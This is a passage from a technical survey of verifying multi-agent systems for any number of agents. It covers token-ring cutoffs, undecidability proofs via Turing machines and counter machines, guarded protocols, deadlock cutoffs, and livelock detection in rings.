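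The method's answers are always correct for interleaved systems, but for concurrent systems only "safe" is always correct, and "unsafe" may be wrong. The formulas for a concurrent system must require every agent that can act to do so, but the method may in effect drop some agents partway through a run, which allows runs that no real group has.

If an unwanted state is reachable, the search finds it after finitely many steps in both kinds of system. If none is reachable, the search may go on forever. Felli and colleagues prove that it always halts for interleaved systems when the formulas are "local", meaning they never directly compare the variables of two different agents. "Agent 1 is in the tunnel and agent 2 is in the tunnel" is local because it describes each agent separately, whereas "Agent 1 is wherever agent 2 is" compares their positions. The formulas for the cannon example are local,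 so the search for that example is certain to end.

If the user stops the search after ten rounds without an answer, the search still proves that no run of fewer than ten steps leads to an unwanted state, however many agents there are. Checking instances one by one, by contrast, covers runs of every length but only up to some number of agents. The encoding splits each move into two of these steps, so the four moves against the cannon took eight steps.

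Backward search does not need the lock condition, but it can check only safety properties. It cannot check whether robots will be connected again and again, or what an agent knows.

### What muddy children can find out

*Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems (technical report)* (Stan and Lin, 2021) is about what agents know when they learn from public announcements. Its main example is an old puzzle in which some of a group of children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father says that at least one child is muddy. He then asks, round after round, whether they know if they are muddy, and all the children hear the answers.

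If only one child is muddy, that child sees no mud and knows at once that they are the muddy one. If two are muddy, each sees one muddy child and waits for that child to answer. When neither answers in the first round, both realise that they are muddy too. With M muddy children, everyone finds out in M rounds. The question is whether a program can prove this for any number of children.

Stan and Lin write each possible situation as a string, such as "mcm" for muddy, clean, muddy. A finite automaton, which reads a string one letter at a time with a fixed amount of memory, can describe infinitely many such strings and so cover every number of children. Checking a property then works as follows:

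1. One automaton describes all the situations that are possible at the start.
2. Another reads two strings side by side, with a mark at one child's position, and accepts them if that child cannot tell the two situations apart. In the puzzle, this means that they differ at most in the marked letter.
3. Each public announcement deletes the situations in which it is false.
4. A child knows a fact if it holds in every remaining situation that the child cannot distinguish from the real one.

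If the formula contains a fixed number of announcements, this procedure always halts with the right answer. In theory, its running time can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, but Stan and Lin report that their tool works well on examples such as the Russian cards problem, in which two players must communicate through public announcements without revealing their cards to a third. The tool handles a version in which the number of cards is not fixed.

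The muddy children need more rounds when more of them are muddy, so no fixed number of announcements is enough. Stan and Lin therefore add an operator that repeats an announcement as often as necessary. This makes the problem undecidable in general, but it becomes decidable if the user supplies a suitable "disappearance relation", which gives the order in which the announcements delete situations. In the puzzle, the father's first statement deletes the situation with no muddy children. If no child then knows whether they are muddy in the first round, this deletes the situations with one muddy child, and so on.

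A program can look for this relation automatically. Stan and Lin use L\*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by testing guesses and correcting them with any counterexamples it finds. The search is guaranteed to end if some finite automaton can recognise the relation, and they prove that the muddy children example meets their condition for halting. Otherwise, the search may run forever. Once the program has a correct relation, its answer is reliable, whether "true" or "false". If the user stops the search before then, the program has established nothing about the property, because its latest guess has not passed the test.

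### Agents that store unbounded data

Most of these methods assume that each agent has finitely many states. An agent that stores a whole number with no upper limit has infinitely many, so the system can be unbounded in its data as well as in its number of agents. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2017), in *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction*, handle both and illustrate their method on a version of the train-gate-controller with infinite data. They first use predicate abstraction, which replaces each stored value with the answers to a finite list of yes-or-no tests. Methods for an unknown number of finite-state agents then apply.

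Suppose each train stores its fuel in whole litres. It may enter the tunnel only with at least two litres, and it burns one litre inside. The designer wants to verify that no train is ever in the tunnel with an empty tank. If the only test is whether the tank is empty, the abstract train can enter with a tank that is "not empty", burn a litre and run out. This failure is spurious, because a real train always has at least one litre left. Adding a second test, whether the tank holds at least two litres, removes it.

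The choice of tests therefore decides whether the method can prove a true property, and in general no finite list of tests is certain to be enough. This kind of abstraction allows everything the real agents can do and possibly more, so a proof that no abstract behaviour violates the property also holds for the real agents. A violation in the abstract system needs checking against the real data, because the real agents may not be able to produce it. If the user stops adding tests while the abstract system still fails, it remains unknown whether the property holds.

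## Agents that pass a token around a ring, and the limit of what can be decided

Several of the methods for swarms may search forever. When agents pass a token around a ring, this can be avoided for many properties if the token carries no data, because checking rings of at most five agents is enough to decide whether those properties hold for rings of every size. If the token can carry a single bit, however, no algorithm can decide even simple safety properties for every agent template.

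### Rings in which five agents are enough

A token ring lets agents share a resource without a central controller. The agents form a circle. One starts with a token, and each agent that holds it passes it clockwise to the next. If agents use the resource only while they hold the token, no two can use it at once.

In 1995, Emerson and Namjoshi studied rings in which all agents run the same finite template. An agent can make some moves at any time and others only while it holds the token. It cannot see its neighbours' states, and because the token carries no data, an agent that receives it learns only that the token has arrived. Every holder must eventually pass the token on. Emerson and Namjoshi found cutoffs for four forms of property. *Reactive Synthesis* (Khalimov, 2018) restates these results. In the table, i + 1 is the next agent clockwise from i.

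| Form of property | Example | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| ∀ i : φ(i) | every agent that requests access eventually gets it | 2 |
| ∀ i : φ(i, i + 1) | no two neighbours eat at the same time | 3 |
| ∀ i ≠ j : φ(i, j) | no two agents use the resource at the same time | 4 |
| ∀ i ≠ j : φ(i, i + 1, j) | no agent writes while two neighbours are both reading | 5 |

The cutoffs do not depend on how many states the template has. Unlike the theorems about trains, they also cover properties that concern only some courses of events, such as "agent i can always get back to its initial state".

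Checking a ring of the cutoff size gives the right answer for every larger ring, but smaller rings can differ, so they need separate checks. For example, one property is that, for any two agents, there is eventually a moment when neither holds the token. This is true in every ring of three or more, because the token has to visit the other agents too. It is false in a ring of two, because one of the agents always holds the token.

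### Why a long row of agents can act like a single one

In a ring of 1,000 agents, "no two agents use the resource at the same time" stands for 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 statements, one for each ordered pair. The ring looks the same from every position, so we only need to check the 999 statements about agent 0 and one other agent. These fall into three cases: the other agent comes directly after agent 0, directly before it, or neither. A ring of four contains all three cases, because agent 1 comes directly after agent 0, agent 3 comes directly before it, and agent 2 is not next to it.

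Take agents 0 and 500 in the large ring. There are 499 other agents between them on each side. In the ring of four, agents 0 and 2 have one other agent between them on each side. The small ring can imitate the large one for these pairs as follows:

1. When agent 0 or agent 500 makes a move of its own, agent 0 or agent 2 in the small ring makes the same move.
2. When agent 0 passes the token to agent 1, agent 0 in the small ring does the same.
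3. While the token travels through agents 1 to 499, agent 1 in the small ring keeps it.
4. When agent 499 passes the token to agent 500, agent 1 in the small ring passes it to agent 2.

The other half of the circle works the same way. The large ring can also imitate the small one, because its 499 agents can pass the token along while the single agent in the small ring holds it. Every holder must eventually pass the token on, so it always comes out at the far end of the row, and agent 500 cannot detect how many agents it has passed through.

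This explains the numbers in the table. The ring needs the named agents, plus one agent for each gap that may lie between them. A single named agent leaves one gap, so the ring needs 2 agents. Two neighbours also leave one gap, so it needs 3. Any two agents can leave two gaps, so it needs 4. Two neighbours and a third agent can also leave two gaps, so it needs 5.

As with the trains, a property cannot use "at the next step". The reason here is that the imitation changes how many moves the token needs to get from one named agent to another. In a ring of n agents, an agent that gives the token away waits at least n − 1 further moves to get it back. A formula with five nested "next step" operators can express that an agent may have the token back five moves after giving it away. If agents can pass the token on immediately, this is true in a ring of six and false in every larger ring. Longer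 formulas do the same for larger sizes, so no single cutoff covers all such properties. Khalimov uses a weaker operator, "the next time agent i itself moves", which can be used safely because the named agents make the same moves in both rings.

Small cutoffs also help in designing agents. In parameterised synthesis, the user supplies only the property, and a program searches for a template that satisfies it at the cutoff size. The cutoff is 4 for an arbiter that grants access to one agent at a time and answers every request. Khalimov reports that an early version of the method found a template for this arbiter in a few seconds, but did not finish within two hours when the property also ruled out unrequested grants. With several improvements to the method, Khalimov generated a 14-state template for AMBA, an industrial protocol for sharing a data bus, in about an hour.

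The search for a template may also run forever. A model checker can always decide whether a given template satisfies a property about any two agents, because the cutoff is 4. But no algorithm can decide, for every property of this form, whether some template satisfies it.

### Other networks, and a correction

Aminof and colleagues extended the result to properties of any k agents and to networks of other shapes. They found these cutoffs:

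- 2k for rings, whether the token can travel in one direction or both;
- k + 1 for cliques, in which every agent can pass the token to every other;
- k + 1 for stars, in which a central agent exchanges the token with each of the others.

A ring needs up to k extra agents because there may be unnamed agents between each named agent and the next. In a clique, the token can go from any unnamed agent to any named one, so one extra agent can represent all the unnamed ones. The figures assume that the token keeps returning to every agent and that the agents cannot choose where it goes.

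The cutoff of 2k for rings applies only when the property introduces every agent with "for any". Khalimov, Jacobs and Bloem claimed in 2013 that it also held for properties that mix "for any" with "there is". Aminof and colleagues, who included Khalimov and Jacobs, corrected this with a counterexample, the property that there are two agents such that every other agent is next to at least one of them. This property refers to three agents, so the claimed cutoff would be 6.

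In a ring of six, agents 1 and 4 satisfy the property, since agent 1 is next to 6 and 2, and agent 4 is next to 3 and 5. In a ring of seven, any two agents and their neighbours include at most six agents, so at least one is left out. The property therefore holds in every ring up to the claimed cutoff and fails in the next larger ring. The printed formula omits the condition "at every moment", and without it the formula would hold in every ring. Cliques and stars keep their cutoff of k + 1 even for mixed properties.

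Some families of networks have no single cutoff for a whole class of properties, even when the token carries no data. Aminof and colleagues cite an example that Clarke and colleagues published in 2004. It uses one template and one family of networks. For each number c, it gives a formula that names only two agents and holds exactly in the networks with at most c agents. No single cutoff works for all of these formulas, as with the earlier template for trips from s to u.

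The formulas can do this by nesting statements about possible futures, such as "there is a course of events after which, in every course of events, …". In a network where the token can take different routes, each level of nesting can describe the choices still open at that point. The formula for c has c levels. Aminof and colleagues proved that if the number of levels and the number of named agents are both limited, every family of networks has a cutoff.

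### Turning the ring into a computer

Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that the parameterised model checking problem is undecidable in general, even though every instance has finitely many states. Suzuki (1988) proved that the problem remains undecidable for identical agents in a one-way ring if the token can carry one of two values.

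The proof for rings uses Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has a finite set of states, a tape divided into cells that each contain a symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, the current state and the symbol in that cell determine which symbol the machine writes there, whether the head moves left or right, and which state comes next. Some machines halt and others run forever. No algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether it halts when it starts on a blank tape.

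We can turn any such machine into a template for agents in a ring. The version here lets the token take more than two values, which makes the steps easier to follow. It assumes that the tape has a left end and that the machine never tries to move past it.

1. **Storage.** Each agent stores the contents of one cell, so n agents provide n cells. The contents are a symbol and, for one cell only, a mark that shows it is the left end of the tape.
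2. **Start.** All cells are blank. The agent that starts with the token marks its own cell as the left end and begins in the machine's initial state.
3. **Writing.** The token acts as the head and carries the machine's current state. The agent that holds it looks up the rule for that state and its own symbol, and then replaces the symbol.
4. **Moving right.** The agent passes the token to the next agent, together with the machine's new state.
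5. **Moving left.** The token cannot go backwards, so the agents shift the whole tape one place to the right. The holder puts its cell's contents on the token and passes it on. Each agent that receives the token stores the contents it brings and sends its own old contents onwards. When the token gets back to the agent that began the round, it brings the contents of the cell to the left. The agent stores these and continues with the machine's new state.
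6. **Running out of space.** If the machine moves right and the next agent has the left-end mark, the tape is full. The agents then abandon the computation and pass the token round forever.
7. **Halting.** If the machine halts, the agent that holds the token enters an error state.

Suppose agents A, B and C store x, y and z, and the machine moves left from B. B sends y to C, C stores y and sends z to A, and A stores z and sends x to B. B now has x, which was on its left, and the order around the ring is still x, y, z. Each agent needs to store only its cell's contents and whether it began the current round, so one finite template works for every n.

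With n agents, the error occurs exactly when the machine halts using at most n cells. For example, if the machine marks three cells, returns to the first and halts, a ring of two agents runs out of space and never reaches the error, but every larger ring does.

A machine that halts takes finitely many steps and so uses finitely many cells, which means that every large enough ring reaches the error state. If the machine never halts, no ring reaches it. The property "no agent ever enters the error state" therefore holds at every size exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that could decide this property for every template could also decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which is impossible.

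The property names a single agent, so its cutoff would be 2 if the token carried no data. The argument for shortening the ring fails here because the unnamed agents store part of the tape. Replacing a row of 499 agents with one would erase the contents of 498 cells, which could change the machine's behavior.

### When a token carries information

Aminof and colleagues show that their cutoffs still apply to a token that carries data if every agent that holds the token can go on to send it with any of the possible values, and every agent without it can go on to receive any value. Agents then cannot use the value to restrict what happens next. *Model Checking Parameterised Multi-Token Systems via the Composition Method* (Aminof and Rubin, 2016) extends decidability to several tokens with data on networks of any shape. It places two conditions on the template, including the fairness assumption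 that Emerson and Namjoshi introduced.

Agents may even choose the data if they can change it only a limited number of times. Emerson and Kahlon found cutoffs for some rings of this kind in 2004, although the cutoffs depend on the size of the template.

A token without data can still carry information if agents choose its direction. Aminof and colleagues proved this for two-way rings in which agents decide which way to send the token and which side to accept it from. Their agents simulate a two-counter machine, a program that stores two whole numbers and can add one, subtract one or test for zero. Such programs can compute anything that a Turing machine can.

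The agent that starts with the token acts as the controller. Each of the others stores one bit for each counter, and the value of a counter is the number of its bits that are 1. To add one to a counter, the agents proceed as follows:

1. The controller chooses a command by sending the token clockwise. Every full round moves all the other agents on to the next of six commands, so the controller repeats this until they reach "add one".
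2. The controller then sends the token anticlockwise, which tells the others to carry out the command.
3. The first agent with a 0 for that counter changes it to 1 and sends the token back clockwise.
4. If every agent already has a 1, the token goes all the way round and reaches the controller from the other side. The controller then knows that there is no space left.

A ring of n agents can count up to n − 1. As with the Turing machine, an error occurs at some ring size exactly when the program halts, so even properties of a single agent are undecidable.

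### What no method can do

Model-checking rings of increasing size is a semi-decision procedure, so it can find any fault but can never confirm that a template is correct. Other methods can confirm this for some templates, as the cutoffs do when the token carries no data, but no method can do so for every correct template.

To see why, suppose some procedure halted with the answer "correct" for every correct template and never for a faulty one. We could alternate its steps with those of the search for faults. One of the two would always halt, and we would then know whether the property holds at every size. No algorithm can decide this for every template, so every sound procedure must leave some correct templates unconfirmed, however long it runs. This also applies to a program that searches for proofs in a fixed formal system.

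Therefore, no algorithm can compute a cutoff for every template, even when the only property to check is "no agent ever enters the error state". An algorithm can't compute an overestimate for every template either, because every number above a cutoff is also a cutoff.

No computable function of a template's number of states can therefore bound the ring size at which a fault first appears. Let g be any computable function, such as 2ˢ or a tower of exponentials with s levels. If every faulty template with s states failed in some ring of at most g(s) agents, g would give us a computable cutoff, which is impossible. So for every such g, some faulty template passes at every size up to g(s), where s is its number of states. By comparison, the doubling template from the start, where agents met in pairs, first failed at only 2ˢ⁻² agents with s states.

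These results rule out a method that works for every template, but a particular template may be easy to verify. If the agents ignore the data on the token, for example, the small cutoffs still apply.

A small change to the Turing-machine ring extends the result to deadlocks. Suppose the agent holding the token keeps it and stops when the machine halts. The other agents can only wait for the token, so no agent can ever move again, which is a global deadlock. If the machine runs forever or runs out of space, the token keeps moving. The ring is therefore free of global deadlocks at every size exactly when the machine never halts, so no algorithm can decide for every template whether its rings are free of global deadlocks at every size.

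If waiting agents also have a private move that they can repeat forever, the halted agent causes a local deadlock instead, and freedom from local deadlocks is undecidable too. In Emerson and Namjoshi's rings, every agent that holds the token must eventually pass it on, so no agent can halt while holding it. Klinkhamer and Ebnenasir proved a similar limit for livelocks in one-way rings without a token, and *Practical Livelock Analysis in Parameterized Unidirectional Rings* (Farahat, 2026) builds on their work.

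### Trees of agents that start other agents

Agents that start other agents form a tree. *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (Delpy, Muscholl and Sutre, June 2026) gives the example of a web scraper, a program that collects links from web pages. When one of its agents finds a new link, it starts another agent to scan the linked page, and this continues down to a fixed depth. Each agent gathers the lists of links from the agents it started, its children, and returns the combined list to its parent.

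In this model, the agents form a tree of any shape, and each agent exchanges messages only with its parent and children. Both sides must be ready at the same moment, and there are finitely many possible messages. The safety question is whether the root, the agent at the top, can reach an error state in at least one such tree.

This is undecidable even for arrays, in which the agents form a single line. A line can store the tape of a Turing machine just as a ring can, and the head can move left without shifting the tape because neighbours can exchange messages in both directions. Delpy and colleagues sketch another proof for trees, in which two branches store the two counters of a two-counter machine. A special symbol at the end of each branch lets the machine test whether a counter is zero.

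Two restrictions make the problem decidable. The more obvious one limits the depth of the tree. If the tree consists only of a root and its children, an algorithm can count how many children are in each state, as in counter abstraction. In the hardest cases, the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the template.

With one more level, the hardest cases take at least Ackermannian time, which grows like Fₙ(n) in the following sequence of functions. The first is F₀(n) = n + 1, and each later function applies the one before it n times, starting from n. This gives F₁(n) = 2n and F₂(n) = n × 2ⁿ. The value of Fₙ(n) is 2 for n = 1 and 8 for n = 2, but for n = 3 it has about 121 million digits. Every further level of the tree raises the bounds on the running time again, so a depth limit makes the problem decidable but still impractical in the worst case.

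The other restriction limits how often an agent switches between communicating with its parent and with its children. Delpy and colleagues call each uninterrupted stretch of either kind of communication a phase. The scraper's agents need three phases: they receive a link from their parent, communicate with their children, and report back to their parent. A standard protocol for electing a leader also needs three.

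For a fixed number of phases, the hardest cases need exponential memory, however deep the tree is. This rises to doubly exponential if the user can choose the number of phases for each check.

Depth matters much less here because an agent and its descendants can exchange only a limited variety of message sequences with the agent's parent. If the template has s states and each agent has at most k phases, a finite automaton with on the order of k(2s)ᵏ⁺¹ states can describe all these sequences. The method works up from near the bottom of the tree, replacing each agent and its descendants with such an automaton. The bound on the automata's size is the same at every level.

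So if the root can reach the error within k phases per agent, it can do so in a tree whose depth is at most on the order of k(2s)ᵏ⁺¹. This bound is effectively a cutoff for depth, though not for the number of children. With five states and three phases, the bound is 3 × 10⁴ = 30,000 levels, up to a constant factor.

With either restriction, the check covers only behaviour within the limit, so a check limited to three phases may miss an error if agents can go through a fourth. The result holds for the whole system only if the design keeps every agent within the limit, as the scraper's does. Delpy and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can always determine this for trees of a given depth.

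## Agents that wait for one another, and whether deadlocks carry over

A cutoff for ordinary properties does not automatically cover deadlocks. When agents wait for one another, checking a system of two may be enough to verify every property of a single agent, even though a deadlock first appears with 18 agents. Adding an agent can also remove a deadlock, or turn one that blocks every agent into one that blocks only some.

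### Why checks of other properties can miss a deadlock

The formulas in most of the theorems so far describe infinite runs, so they do not cover a global deadlock, which ends a run after finitely many moves. Many multi-agent models make every run infinite by letting agents do nothing, but then, as with the trains, a stuck system looks the same as an idle one. Both satisfy safety properties, because nothing bad happens, and violate liveness properties, because the required events never occur.

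A local deadlock leaves an infinite run, because some agents keep moving. But whether an agent can move may depend on the states of all the others, so "Agent 1 can never move again" is a statement about the whole group, even though it names only one agent. A cutoff for properties of one agent therefore need not apply to it.

Liveness properties raise a further problem, because they usually need a fair scheduler. Suppose we assume that every agent moves infinitely often and then verify that every waiting agent gets its turn. A system that always traps some agent would pass, because none of its runs meets the assumption. Außerlechner, Jacobs and Khalimov (2015), in *Tight Cutoffs for Guarded Protocols with Fairness*, avoid this by splitting the task into three checks:

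1. No run ends in a global deadlock.
2. No agent gets trapped in a local deadlock under strong fairness, which means that any agent able to move infinitely often does move infinitely often.
3. The property holds in every run in which all agents move infinitely often.

Strong fairness does not rule out runs with local deadlocks, since it lets the scheduler ignore an agent that can never move. If a system passes the first two checks, all agents move infinitely often in every strongly fair run, so the third check covers all of those runs.

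### Waiting for another agent to arrive or to leave

In 2000, Emerson and Kahlon introduced guarded protocols, in which a move can have a guard, a condition on the states of the other agents. A disjunctive guard requires at least one other agent to be in one of the states the guard lists. A conjunctive guard requires every other agent to be in one of the listed states, as in "no other agent is writing". They assume that every conjunctive guard lists the initial state, so an agent that has not yet started cannot block the others.

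A made-up sentry rota shows how an extra agent can remove a deadlock when guards are disjunctive. Each agent goes from a rest room to a gate, then to a tower, then back. It can leave the rest room at any time, but it can leave the gate or the tower only if another agent is at the same post.

With two agents, both end up at the gate, and one moves on to the tower. Each is now alone at its post and can never leave, which is a global deadlock. With three or more agents, either someone is in the rest room or two agents share a post, so someone can always move. No agent can be trapped either, because any agent that keeps moving passes through both posts repeatedly and lets whoever is there leave. The rota therefore always deadlocks with one or two agents and never with three or more.

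The two-key example from the start shows the opposite effect with conjunctive guards. Each agent begins at a desk, where it can do other work any number of times. It can pick up key A or key B if no other agent has that key. A job needs both keys, so an agent with one key can finish and return to its desk only if no agent has the other key.

A single agent never gets stuck. With two agents, each may pick up one key and wait forever for the other key, which causes a global deadlock, a complete standstill. With three agents, there is never a global deadlock because the third can always work at its desk, but the two agents holding the keys are still trapped. If a test checks only for global deadlocks, the system appears to fail with two agents and work with three. Language-model agents that compete for shared resources can get stuck in a similar way.

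### How many agents a deadlock check needs

The table gives cutoffs from Außerlechner and colleagues and separates global from local deadlocks, as Jacobs and Sakr do. Here s is the number of states in the template, and k is the number of agents named in the property. The system may also contain one agent that runs a different template, and the cutoffs do not include that agent.

| What to check | Disjunctive guards | Conjunctive guards |
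|---|---|---|
| Property of k agents, any scheduler | s + k + 1 | k + 1 |
| Property of k agents, all agents move infinitely often | 2s + k − 1 | k + 1 (a) |
| Global deadlock | 2s − 1 | 2s − 2 |
| Local deadlock, any scheduler | s + 2 | s + 1 (b) |
| Local deadlock, strong fairness | 2s − 1 | 2s − 2 (a, b) |

Result (a) holds only for runs in which every agent that keeps moving returns to its initial state infinitely often. Result (b) holds only if each guard excludes a single state.

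For ordinary properties, conjunctive systems have small cutoffs because removing agents cannot block a move, so the k named agents can behave the same way without the others. The formulas describe infinite runs, so the cutoff includes one more agent to keep the run going if the named agents stop.

Checking for deadlocks requires more agents because removing an agent may free one that was stuck. Außerlechner and colleagues prove that the bound of 2s − 2 agents, where s is the number of states, cannot be improved for conjunctive systems in general. For every s, they give a template that deadlocks with 2s − 2 agents but not with 2s − 3. An agent in this template stays stuck only while every state except the initial one contains another agent, so a deadlock needs two agents in each of those states. With ten states, the deadlock needs 18 agents, so an exhaustive check of 17 does not find it.

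In conjunctive systems, if a larger group can reach a global deadlock, so can a group of 2s − 2 agents. The converse does not hold, because a global deadlock in a small group may become a local deadlock in a larger one, as with the two keys. Außerlechner and colleagues prove only that if the small group can reach a global deadlock, every larger group has a global or a local deadlock.

### Rebuilding a standstill with fewer agents

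The bound of 2s − 1 for global deadlocks in disjunctive systems has a fairly short proof. Suppose that 1,000 agents run a template with ten states and have come to a standstill. Some states may contain a single stuck agent, while others are crowded, with at least two. A small group can reach the same kind of standstill as follows:

1. For each agent that is stuck alone in its state, one agent in the small group repeats its whole history.
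2. For each crowded state, one agent repeats the history of the first agent to get there, and then stays.
3. For each state that the agents from the crowded states only passed through, one agent arrives with the first of them and waits until the last of them leaves. It then follows that last agent to a crowded state.

While the small group moves, it occupies every state a guard might need, so each copied move is still possible. The agents in step 3 must eventually leave, because an agent left behind in an otherwise empty state might let a stuck agent move.

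At the end, the small group occupies the same states as the large one. An agent that was stuck alone in its state still sees the same states, so it is still stuck. Agents in a crowded state were stuck even with others in that state, so a single agent there is stuck too.

Let u be the number of states with one stuck agent, w the number of crowded states, and v the number of states in step 3. The small group has u + v + w agents. No state is counted in both u and w, or in both v and w, so u + w and v + w are each at most s. Adding these inequalities shows that u + v + w is at most 2s − w. Since 1,000 agents cannot all be alone in ten states, w is at least 1, so the small group needs at most 2s − 1 = 19 agents.

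Deadlocks in disjunctive systems also carry over to larger groups, but only from s + 1 agents, where s is the number of states each agent has. When all agents are deadlocked in a group of that size, at least two must share a state because there are more agents than states. An extra agent can then follow one of those two and get stuck in the same state. In a local deadlock, the extra agent can follow an agent that keeps moving. The guard rota has three states, so this argument applies only to groups of four or more, and the deadlock with two agents can disappear when more are added.

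### Smaller cutoffs, and cases without one

Two templates with the same number of states may interact in very different ways, so Jacobs and Sakr count guards as well as states. Suppose a template has 1,000 states but only three different guards. For local deadlocks under strong fairness, the table's cutoff for conjunctive guards is 1,998, subject to its two conditions. Jacobs and Sakr reduce it to twice the number of guards plus one, which is 7. For disjunctive guards, they replace 2s − 1 with the number of states plus the number of guards, which reduces the cutoff from 1,999 to 1,003.

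They also cover some templates whose guards exclude several states at once, such as the read-write protocol, where an agent can start to write only if no other agent is reading or writing. This template has two guards, so its cutoff for local deadlocks under strong fairness is 5. Checking a system of that size reveals the local deadlock described earlier, in which readers take turns and a writer waits forever. Fair scheduling does not prevent it, because the writer is never able to move.

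Jacobs and Sakr repair the protocol by adding a guard that stops agents from queueing to read while another agent is waiting to write. The current readers then finish without new ones joining them, and the writer can write. The guard raises the cutoff to 7. For global deadlocks, the repaired protocol's cutoff is 1, because most of its states cannot contribute to one.

No usable cutoff is known for local deadlocks with arbitrary conjunctive guards. Jacobs and Sakr show why with a template in which one agent stays stuck as long as other agents occupy a or b, and also c or d. The others can keep moving only if they alternate between these states. Each of the four states lies on its own loop, and each loop needs two agents, one in the state and one on its way there. The deadlock therefore needs at least nine agents, including the stuck one.

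With two more loops, the deadlock needs 13 agents. If the loops are also longer, each needs three agents, and the total rises to 19. Lengthening the loops adds states but no new guards. Jacobs and Sakr conclude that any general cutoff would have to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of states, and that the number of guards alone cannot limit it.

Emerson and Kahlon proved in 2003 that the parameterised model checking problem is undecidable for systems that mix conjunctive and disjunctive guards, even for specifications without the next-step operator.

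### Rings that deadlock at some sizes only

In a ring where each agent sees only its neighbours, deadlocks may keep appearing and disappearing however large the ring grows. Suppose each agent holds 0, 1 or 2 and may start with any of them. An agent can change its value to one more than its left neighbour's, where 0 comes after 2, and is stuck exactly when it already holds that value.

In a global deadlock, the values must therefore rise by one at every step around the ring and return to where they started. This is possible only if the number of agents is divisible by 3, as in 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2. Checking all 81 combinations with four agents and all 243 with five reveals no deadlock, but three of the 729 combinations with six agents are deadlocks. Rings of seven and eight agents have no deadlocks, but a ring of nine does.

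Whether this ring has a cutoff depends on how we define "cutoff". If we check every size up to a limit, a limit of 3 is enough to show that some ring can deadlock. But if one size has to match every larger size, as in Jacobs and Sakr's definition, no cutoff exists.

Farahat and Ebnenasir (2011), in *Local Reasoning for Global Convergence of Parameterized Rings*, give a general way to find the sizes at which a ring can deadlock:

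1. List every combination of values that one agent can read, including its own.
2. Keep only the combinations in which the agent is stuck.
3. Draw an arrow from one combination to another if two adjacent agents could read them at the same time.
4. Look for closed walks, which follow the arrows back to where they began and may visit a combination more than once.

A closed walk of n steps in the graph describes a ring of n stuck agents, and every global deadlock gives such a walk. In the example with three values, the stuck combinations are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0), with the left neighbour's value first. These combinations are the graph's arrows, and they form a single cycle of length 3, so a ring can deadlock exactly when its size is a multiple of 3. The graph stays the same size however many agents the ring contains.

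This works because the agents may start with any values, so every possible deadlock counts. With a fixed starting state, we would also need to decide whether the agents can reach the deadlock, and the ring that simulates a Turing machine showed that this is undecidable in general.

### A protocol that works only with five agents

Farahat and Ebnenasir study protocols that should reach an acceptable state from any starting state and may then stop, so the designer wants some deadlocks. They prove that rings of all sizes are free of unwanted deadlocks exactly when no closed walk contains an unacceptable combination.

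In one example, agents in a ring have to form pairs until no two neighbours are both unpaired. Each agent points left, right or at itself, and two neighbours form a pair when they point at each other. Each agent can read its own value and both neighbours' values, which gives 27 combinations. A program generated rules that work for five agents.

With four agents, the same rules allow an unwanted deadlock in which the agents point left, self, right, left. The last two form a pair. The first two are neighbours without partners, but no agent can move.

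Farahat and Ebnenasir found two cycles through the unacceptable combination, of lengths 4 and 6, and concluded that rings are free of unwanted deadlocks unless their size is a multiple of 4 or 6. However, a closed walk can also detour through acceptable combinations. We can add "right, left" or "self, right, left" to the stuck ring of four any number of times, and by the printed rules every agent is still stuck. For example, seven agents can get stuck pointing left, self, right, left, self, right, left.

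The deadlocked sizes are therefore 4 + 2a + 3b, where a and b are any whole numbers from 0 upwards. This covers every size from four upwards except five, the size for which the program generated the rules.

Another set of rules, which the program generated for six agents, does work for other numbers of agents. Farahat and Ebnenasir model-checked it with five, six, seven and eight agents and found no deadlocks outside the acceptable states. Those checks alone leave open the possibility of such a deadlock with nine agents, but the graph rules it out because none of its closed walks contains an unacceptable combination.

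### Livelocks are harder to rule out

A ring that never deadlocks may still run forever without making progress. In another of Farahat and Ebnenasir's examples, each agent holds 0 or 1 and copies its left neighbour whenever their values differ. The aim is for all agents to agree, and they can all be stuck only when they do, so there are no unwanted deadlocks at any size.

But four agents can go through the states 1000, 1100, 0100, 0110, 0111, 0011, 1011 and 1001, and then return to 1000, so the block of ones moves around the ring forever. This can happen with three or more agents, but not with two, because the first move makes two agents agree.

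A deadlock is a single set of values that must fit together around the ring. A livelock must also fit together over time, because each agent's moves have to match its left neighbour's and eventually repeat. Klinkhamer and Ebnenasir proved that no algorithm can always decide whether rings of every size are free of livelocks. Their 2019 paper, *On the verification of livelock-freedom and self-stabilization on parameterized rings*, covers identical, deterministic agents that cannot move twice in a row unless their left neighbour moves in between. A semi-decision procedure can find any livelock in such rings, but it may run forever if there is none.

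In *Decidability of Livelock Detection for Parameterized Self-Disabling Unidirectional Rings*, Farahat (2026) claims the opposite for the same kind of ring. The algorithm starts with all the moves in the template and repeatedly deletes any that fail either of two tests. A move must be part of some repeating cycle of an agent's own values, and it must fit between two successive moves that the right neighbour could make. If no moves are left, the algorithm reports that rings of every size are free of livelocks. Otherwise, it reports a livelock.

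The first answer is reliable, because the algorithm never deletes a move that occurs in a real livelock. The second can be wrong, as the following template shows. Each agent counts from 0 to 4 and then returns to 0, under these conditions:

| Move | Value the left neighbour must hold |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 or 3 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 or 4 |
| 3 to 4 | 3 or 0 |
| 4 to 0 | 1 |

Every move passes both tests, so the algorithm deletes nothing and wrongly reports a livelock. An agent can go from 4 to 0 only when its left neighbour holds 1, and its next move requires that neighbour to hold 0. The neighbour can only count upwards, so it needs four moves to get from 1 to 0. It must also make at least one move before each of the agent's other four moves. For every five moves by an agent, its left neighbour must therefore make at least eight. In a livelock, each agent would have to move more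 often than the one on its right, which is impossible all the way around a ring, so every ring eventually stops.

Farahat's proof assumes that every pair of successive moves has a matching move by the left neighbour, but the algorithm ensures only that each move matches some pair. The algorithm is still useful as a one-sided test, because its running time does not depend on the size of the ring and an answer of "free" applies to rings of every size.

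### Proving directly that no deadlock can occur

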